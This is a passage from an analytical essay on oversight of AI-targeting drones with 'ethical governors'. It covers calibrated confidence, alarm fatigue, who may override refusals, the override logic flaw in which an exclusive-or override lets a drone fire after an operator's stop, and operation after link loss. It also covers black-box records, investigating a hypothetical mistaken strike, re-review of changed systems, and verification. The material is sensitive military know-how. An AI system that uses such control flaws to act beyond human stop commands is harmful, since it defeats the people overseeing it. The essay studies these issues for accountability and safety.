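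Confidence scores can also help if they are high when the software is right and low when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), several AI systems were each right 66% of the time but differed in AUC. For every 0.1 increase in AUC, the accuracy of people and AI together rose by about two percentage points relative to the better of the two alone. An army could therefore make better decisions with a classifier that makes just as many mistakes, if its confidence scores better distinguish those mistakes from correct answers.

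Marusich and colleagues cite other experiments in which information about uncertainty improved decisions and a permanent disclaimer helped people rely on a language model more appropriately. Some other interventions reduced overreliance but took more time, so they suit planning better than a final approach. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that favours designs that make people verify the output themselves.

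Operators also need practice that includes failures. The participants in Marusich's experiment learned after every decision whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines ten studies that gave people such feedback. Drone operators may never get this feedback in combat, because the video ends at impact and nobody may find out who was in the truck. A simulator can provide it, and can mix trucks carrying drainpipes in among the launchers.

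### When the governor refuses

A governor's refusals can also mislead people, especially if most are false alarms. Suppose the targeting software proposes 1,000 attacks, 10 of them unlawful. The governor correctly refuses 9 of these but also refuses 5% of the 990 lawful attacks, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 refusals, or 15%, are justified. An operator who overrides every refusal will be right 85% of the time, and all 10 unlawful attacks will go ahead.

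Alarm fatigue sets in when people get so many false or meaningless alarms that they stop paying attention. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators had to press a key to proceed, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. When real faults occurred, they pressed it again, and patients received overdoses. Too many warnings at once can be as bad as too many over time. According to CSET, many simultaneous alerts made it hard for the pilots of Air France Flight 447 to recognize that the aircraft had stalled before it crashed in 2009.

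An ethical governor has an advantage over the therapy machine because its refusals usually need no response. The drone can hold fire and keep searching without anyone pressing a key. If a hospital causes 20 refusals as the drone circles, the display could show them as one line. It could interrupt the operator only when a decision is needed. The line should give the rule and the evidence, for example "listed hospital 180 metres from aim point, list dated 3 May".

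Lowering the false-alarm rate greatly increases the share of refusals that are justified. If the governor in the example wrongly refused only 0.5% of lawful attacks, it would produce about 5 false refusals, and 64% of all refusals would be justified. Engineers should lower the rate by improving maps and sensors, because loosening the constraints would probably make the governor miss more unlawful attacks.

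### Who may override a refusal?

According to CSET, Airbus sets hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing traditionally uses soft limits that warn pilots but let them go further. Both approaches have had fatal accidents, but both have good safety records when the aircraft maker applies them consistently and explains them to crews.

A weapon could use both. Nobody should be able to override the permitted area or the list of protected sites while the drone is in flight. If a hospital has lost its legal protection, the commander can have lawyers examine the evidence and load a new list for a later mission. The armed force will lose some lawful opportunities to attack this way, which is usually tolerable.

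Warnings that depend on a classifier, such as "possible ambulance", are less certain, and a person may have better information than the drone. A soft limit makes sense here, but the operator who wants the attack should not decide alone. A second person could approve the override after naming the evidence that the drone lacks. The override should cover one target for a short time and be recorded for investigators. It should never fire the weapon by itself. The governor should repeat all its other checks, and a separate command should release the attack, to avoid repeating the mistake with the Patriot launchers.

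Any operator with access to the controls should be able to stop an attack immediately and without giving a reason. The exception is a weapon for which holding fire can be dangerous, such as a ship's gun defending against a missile.

### When the governor raises no objection

If a governor often refuses attacks, people may begin to treat the absence of a refusal as legal approval. Researchers call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because no alert appeared. The experiment with the cadets could not measure such errors, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. These errors may be the more dangerous kind for a governor, since its map can omit a hospital and its rules cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate.

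The absence of a warning can also mean different things in different conditions. Suppose there are civilians near one target in five, and the drone never raises a false alarm. In clear weather it detects civilians 90% of the time, so if it detects nobody, the chance that civilians are present is 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. In smoke it detects them only 40% of the time, and the chance rises to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8), or about 13%, although the operator sees the same empty warning panel.

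A green light or the word "lawful" would be a bad way for the governor to report its result. "No civilians detected; north side hidden by smoke" is more accurate and still short. Before launch, the commander also has to know which legal questions the governor does not check.

Athena AI, a real Australian system, raises this problem. It advises people who choose targets and does not attack anything itself. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes software that looks for signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury, and alerts the operator that a person or object cannot be targeted. The project drew on Galliott and Scholz's proposed minimal system, which only protects and never selects a target.

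The developers began with difficult targeting scenarios written by a former military legal officer. Workshops with lawyers, philosophers and human factors experts then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months to account for the software's performance and changes in the law. Operators can see the AI's confidence levels and the probability of blast damage. Roberson and colleagues say that operators need training to read the confidence ratings and know when to cross-check them.

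Much of this is sensible. An operator cannot get the blast estimate from watching the video, and the estimate changes as a vehicle moves through a town. But a system that marks people who cannot lawfully be targeted may make everyone without a mark look like a lawful target. A farmer carrying a spade has no emblem, has not surrendered and is not wounded, so his protection depends on the software recognizing him as a non-combatant. The paper, whose authors include people from the company and its funder, does not report how operators performed with and without Athena AI. A buyer should ask for that comparison, including the number of unmarked civilians whom operators approved as targets.

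### After the link is lost

Jamming, hills or a damaged antenna can cut the operator's link to the drone at any moment. The operator can then no longer cancel attacks, which puts the drone at the end of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale that they consider incompatible with meaningful human control. An armed force that relies on an operator's veto should therefore have the drone stop attacking when the link fails, unless the reviewer has also approved it for use without that veto.

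If the drone may continue when no operator is available to respond, the governor has to treat every unanswered warning, such as "possible ambulance, confirm?", as a refusal. Nobody can read the drone's explanations at this point, but it can store them for a later investigation.

The commander's knowledge of the area also goes out of date. Suppose a survey finds no civilians, and civilians enter the area at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that some have arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/5), which is about 10% after half an hour and 45% after three hours. Without a communications link, the governor cannot request a new survey, but it can enforce a time limit. A commander who accepts at most a 10% chance would set the limit at half an hour after the survey, including the flight to the area.

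Rules that stop the drone from attacking when it loses its link to the operator give the enemy a reason to jam that link. Commanders will therefore want to let the drone continue without the link, and over an empty stretch of sea they may have a good case. Over a town, jamming is likely in the same conditions in which the drone most needs the operator. If the army cannot accept calling off the attack when the link fails, it should choose another weapon for that mission.

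## Keeping records, investigating attacks and re-approving changed systems

A drone that loses its radio link may attack with nobody watching, so its records can be the only account of how it chose the target. Investigators need these records to find out what went wrong, and reviewers need them to decide whether the army should keep using the drone. The army has to choose what to record before the first mission, because nobody can recover a picture or setting that the drone never saved.

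### What the drone has to record

| Record | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
| Camera pictures and other sensor data, with times | See what the drone could see, and run the classifier on the same input |
| Exact versions of the classifier, rules, maps and lists | Load the software and data that the drone used |
| Labels, confidence scores and thresholds | Find out how close the decision was |
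| The assertions the governor received, and its result for each rule | Check that it applied its rules correctly |
| Warnings, and when they appeared on a screen | Establish what the operator could have known |
| Overrides and cancelled attacks | Find out who changed the outcome, and why |
| Names of those who approved, configured and launched the drone | Know whom to interview |

The pictures and software versions are the most important records, because engineers can use them to recompute much of the rest. If they run the same classifier on the same picture, they should get the same score, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If they have a score of 0.94 but no picture, they know only that the classifier was confident about something. The drone also has to save records often enough. If it dives at 50 metres per second and saves one record per second, it travels 50 metres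 between records, and a building site could come into view in that time.

Many attack drones explode on impact and destroy their recorders. Such a drone could transmit its records during the dive, starting with the smallest. The values of 20 assertions fit into 20 bits, and the time, position and software versions might take another hundred bytes, whereas one picture could take a million. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the drone could drop a small recorder before it dives, but someone would have to find it. A reviewer should ask how often the records survived in trials.

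### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). Like a flight data recorder, it would continuously save sensor data and the robot's internal status. They argue that this record will be critical for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident.

Charisi and colleagues want the box to also record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator can discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. If the governor works by simulating possible actions, investigators could also replay the simulation to see what alternatives the robot had. This should work well when the mistake is in the governor's rules. But if the governor approved an attack because the classifier had mislabelled a truck, its recorded states would include the wrong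 label but not why the classifier produced it.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The box must store the date and time, the robot's name and manufacturer, and the name and contact details of a responsible person. The robot's version number, its camera pictures and the reasons for its decisions are optional.

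That flexibility makes sense for a standard covering many kinds of robot, but a weapon's recorder could meet every requirement and still be useless to an investigator. An armed force should make those fields compulsory and store the mission settings where new records cannot overwrite them.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested the recorder by staging an accident with volunteers. One played Paul, a warehouse worker wearing a powered frame that helps the arms lift heavy loads. In the story, Paul scuffles with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work without a supervisor, the frame loses power while he is lifting a box, and the box knocks him unconscious. Two investigators who had not seen the script interviewed everyone involved and examined the log, which the recorder had updated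 once a second.

The investigators were confident that the power had failed, because every measurement had dropped to zero when Paul fell. They could not establish whether he had pushed his colleague. The log contained no arm movements during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the log. The same doubt could arise with a weapon. If a drone's log contains no warning about civilians, investigators need to know whether the detector found nobody or was not running. The drone should therefore record the condition of each sensor along with its readings.

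### Recording who took responsibility

A black box mostly records what a machine did. Arkin's Responsibility Advisor also records what people agreed to beforehand. Arkin and colleagues built part of it into their MissionLab simulator, where the operator goes through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the software checks these with a server.
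2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. The software presents each obligation to use lethal force in plain text, with related cases from the news. The operator accepts the obligations one at a time.
4. The software presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

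The plain text comes from the description that Arkin and colleagues store with each constraint. This description may not match the formula that the governor applies, as with the cultural property rule. An operator can therefore accept responsibility for a slightly different rule from the one the weapon will follow.

During the mission, the operator can stop an attack immediately, with what Arkin described to Hyman as "a big red button". To force an attack that the governor has refused, the operator has to read and tick off each rule the attack would violate, and two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, have to authorize the override separately. The system logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against such overrides and suggest it may be wise to leave them out of the design.

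The published logic for overrides can let a weapon fire after its operator has tried to stop it. Let G be 1 when the governor permits an attack, and V be 1 when there is an override. The weapon can fire when G ⊕ V is 1, where ⊕ means "exclusive or" and gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. An override therefore reverses whatever the governor decides. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator presses the red button to override it. The result is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and the drone holds fire. A hospital then comes within range, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still active, the result is now 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, and the drone can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it again whenever the governor's decision changed. A separate stop command that always takes priority would be safer.

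An experimenter acting as an untrained user tried the advisor on two missions, including the Taliban funeral, and the advisor displayed the relevant rules. This early trial did not measure whether the advisor makes operators follow the law more closely.

The advisor is partly a reply to Sparrow, who argues that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because holding the commanding officer responsible for their actions would be unjust. Arkin and colleagues think that assigning responsibility openly at every step can solve this problem. A typed name is good evidence that an officer agreed to launch the drone and saw its rules, but it gives the officer no more control over the drone. Matthias argued that the operator of a machine that learns cannot predict what it will do. Arkin and colleagues answer that their ethical components do not use that kind of learning, and that people can inspect every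 change to the rules. This answer is convincing for the governor but does not cover a targeting classifier, which is the kind of software Matthias had in mind.

### A strike on a builder's truck

Suppose the launcher drone loses its link at 14:31 and ten minutes later destroys a builder's truck carrying drainpipes, killing the driver. The army had approved the drone for use without a link in open country, with a threshold of 0.95 for launchers. Investigators find the recorder that the drone dropped before its dive, and read the following:

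- The classifier labelled the truck a launcher, with a highest score of 0.94.
- The threshold was 0.90. An officer had lowered it from 0.95 two days earlier.
- The truck was inside the permitted area, and no listed site was within range of the blast.
- The order to attack launchers was active, and the governor permitted the attack.

Engineers give the recorded assertions to a copy of the governor and get the same result, which shows that the original followed its rules. They can also establish that with the approved threshold of 0.95 the drone would not have attacked when it did, because no picture of the truck had scored that high by then. They cannot tell from the log whether it would have attacked a few seconds later from closer range.

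Engineers find it harder to establish why the classifier labelled the truck a launcher. A heat map highlights the pipes. When the engineers cover the pipes in the picture, the score falls to 0.30, but it stays at 0.91 when they cover an equally large part of the cab. This is decent evidence that the pipes caused the label, but covering part of a picture can itself lower the score. The engineers therefore photograph a similar truck from the same angle with and without pipes. The average score is 0.92 with pipes and 0.15 without.

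The photographs are much better evidence, although they do not show how training produced this weakness. The investigators' report should therefore give the test results and present the explanation as the engineers' interpretation.

Examining the classifier won't show what people knew, so the investigators have to ask the officer why the threshold changed and whether anyone told the commander. They need the briefing to see whether it mentioned that the drone mislabels trucks carrying long pipes. They also have to find out whether the commander read it and whether anyone knew that builders were working nearby.

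### Why a technical cause does not settle responsibility

The drone's log could be identical in two different cases. In one, the commander knew about the builders and the problem with pipes but launched the drone anyway. In the other, the supplier had concealed the test results, and nobody in the army had reason to suspect a problem. The pipes caused the mislabelling in both cases, but the commander's legal position would be much worse in the first.

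Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* explains that investigators must distinguish between a foreseen risk that the law permits, an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and harm that someone could have foreseen and prevented, which could be a violation. According to SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm conflict and arms control institute, some experts would judge this by the reasonable commander standard, using the information reasonably available at the time.

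Convicting a person of a war crime usually requires proof of their state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for example, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. A commander who sincerely believed that the truck was a launcher did not intend to attack civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict.

A state can be responsible even when no individual has committed a crime, but states disagree about malfunctions. SIPRI quotes the American view that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those due to malfunctions. These positions differ less than they appear to, because the Swiss one concerns unlawful acts, and there is no settled view on when a mistaken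 attack is unlawful.

In the strike on the truck, the governor applied its rules correctly, but an officer had lowered a threshold without a review, so "malfunction" would be a poor description. SIPRI suggests that engineers could list possible failures during development and classify each one, for example as an "accident" or an "error". The list would help investigators, but they should not rely on the classification, because the same failure can be an accident in one attack and the result of negligence in another.

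Magdalena Pacholska, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, accepts that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but argues that it raises no unique issues for state responsibility. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) also disputes that gaps in accountability for mistakes in war are inevitable. Türkiye was less certain, telling the UN expert group that it remains unsettled which individual is responsible, and on what factual basis, when a system engages a target without human intervention, according to a UN transcript. The chair replied that this was why the text included terms such as traceability. Good records help establish the factual basis, but they cannot determine who had a legal duty to know about the pipes.

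Just Security also says that harm involving AI may come more often from collective failures, such as poor training or insufficient testing, than from one person's intentional misconduct. It therefore recommends that states consider their own responsibility for a broader range of violations than war crimes. After the strike on the truck, investigators should ask why the officer changed the threshold and also why one officer could change it alone.

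### When does a change need a new review?

A small change to a threshold can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the army has kept the scores of 2,000 civilian trucks from its trials. Six scored at least 0.95, and another 22 scored between 0.90 and 0.95. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would therefore raise the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 1.4%, almost five times as high. If the army required a new review only after changes to the program code, it would not review this change.

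The December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS says states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The United Arab Emirates supported this kind of threshold because states would not have to review every minor amendment. The United States proposed reviewing changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Under either threshold, the army has to measure a change's effect to know whether the weapon needs a review. It should therefore run a short set of tests after every change, and send the weapon back to the lawyers if any result falls outside limits set at the original approval.

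The tests depend on what has changed:

| Change | Earlier evidence that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Error rates, calibration and explanations | Trials in every approved setting, including known problems such as drainpipes; checks of the explanations |
| Different threshold | Detection and false-alarm rates | Calculations from stored scores; some realistic trials |
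| New or edited rule | Proofs about the whole set of rules | Model checking; scenarios written by lawyers |
| New map or list of protected sites | Results near the places that changed | A simulated run of the planned route |
| New camera or processor | Error rates, reaction times, and assumptions behind the proofs | Perception trials and timing tests |
| New display or crew training | Results from trials with operators | Trials with ordinary crews |
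| New area, season or enemy camouflage | Perception results, even though the weapon is unchanged | Perception trials in the new conditions |

A retrained classifier takes the most work to re-approve because it can make different mistakes at the same overall rate. Suppose the old version mislabels 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, all of them trucks carrying pipes, and the new version also mislabels 10, all of them buses. Keeping the weapon away from building sites would no longer prevent these mistakes. Engineers should compare the two versions picture by picture. They cannot count the old version's successful trials towards the new version's total, so they may need thousands more trials. Proofs about the governor still hold if nobody has changed it.

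An army whose enemy repaints its vehicles every week cannot wait months for each review. The reviewer could approve a narrow range of changes in advance, such as retraining on new pictures of enemy vehicles, provided the new version passes fixed tests and does not raise any false-alarm rate above an agreed limit. The supplier should not have the test pictures, because a classifier trained on them would pass too easily. The drone should arm only if its software, thresholds and rules match an approved list, a check that would have kept the drone with the lowered threshold on the ground.

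Suppliers can also be a source of unreviewed changes, a concern that has reached the American courts. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), by the technology news site The Next Web, the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law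 was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

An army can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed copy of a supplier's model on its own computers and testing every update before installing it, but it will then wait longer for corrections to dangerous faults.

### Can another state check the weapon?

A drone that needs an operator's approval for every attack can look exactly like one that does not. The difference may be a single setting, which would not show up in satellite images.

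The rolling text would do little to help other states. It encourages them to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial restrictions, and leaves investigations to each state's internal mechanisms. In September, Russia called even the paragraph on investigations an attempt to interfere in internal affairs, and the United States said that it presented good practice as an obligation. Pakistan argued that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. A treaty with inspections looks distant. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November Review Conference.

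The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armed forces would keep records of their attacks as evidence that people had controlled the weapons, and cryptography would protect the records against later changes. One way to do this uses a hash function h, which turns any file into a short code. Finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. Each code can also include the previous one:

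cₖ = h(cₖ₋₁, rₖ)

Here rₖ is record number k and cₖ is its code. The army could send its latest code to an international body every day without revealing the records. If it later has to reveal them, anyone can recompute the codes, and a change to record 57 would alter every code from 57 onwards. The draft standard for the ethical black box uses a simpler, non-cryptographic checksum, which detects accidental damage, but someone who altered a record could compute a new checksum.

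A matching code shows that nobody has changed a record since the army sealed it. But the record may have been false from the start, and the army may have left out some attacks. The army can also refuse to open the records.

Inspectors could instead examine the software. Charisi and colleagues imagine an "Ethics Markup Language", a standard format in which regulators could read a robot's ethical rules. This would suit a governor, but inspectors would have to test a classifier, and the tests could reveal to an army's rivals which camouflage defeats its drones. For nuclear arms control, Britain and Norway have developed an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead and displays only whether it meets an agreed standard. A sealed computer could similarly run a classifier on agreed test pictures and report only "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have to trust the computer, and the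 result would cover only conditions that resemble the test pictures.

An army could also load different software minutes after the inspectors left. A tamper-resistant chip in each drone could make this harder by signing a code that identifies the software the drone is running. Inspectors could compare this code with the one for the approved version, but they would still have to find every drone, including any without the chip.

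An opponent can sometimes inspect a weapon's software without permission, as Ukrainian officials say they did with the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Encryption could have prevented this, but it would also block an independent investigator trying to find out why three civilians died, unless the drone's makers handed over the key.
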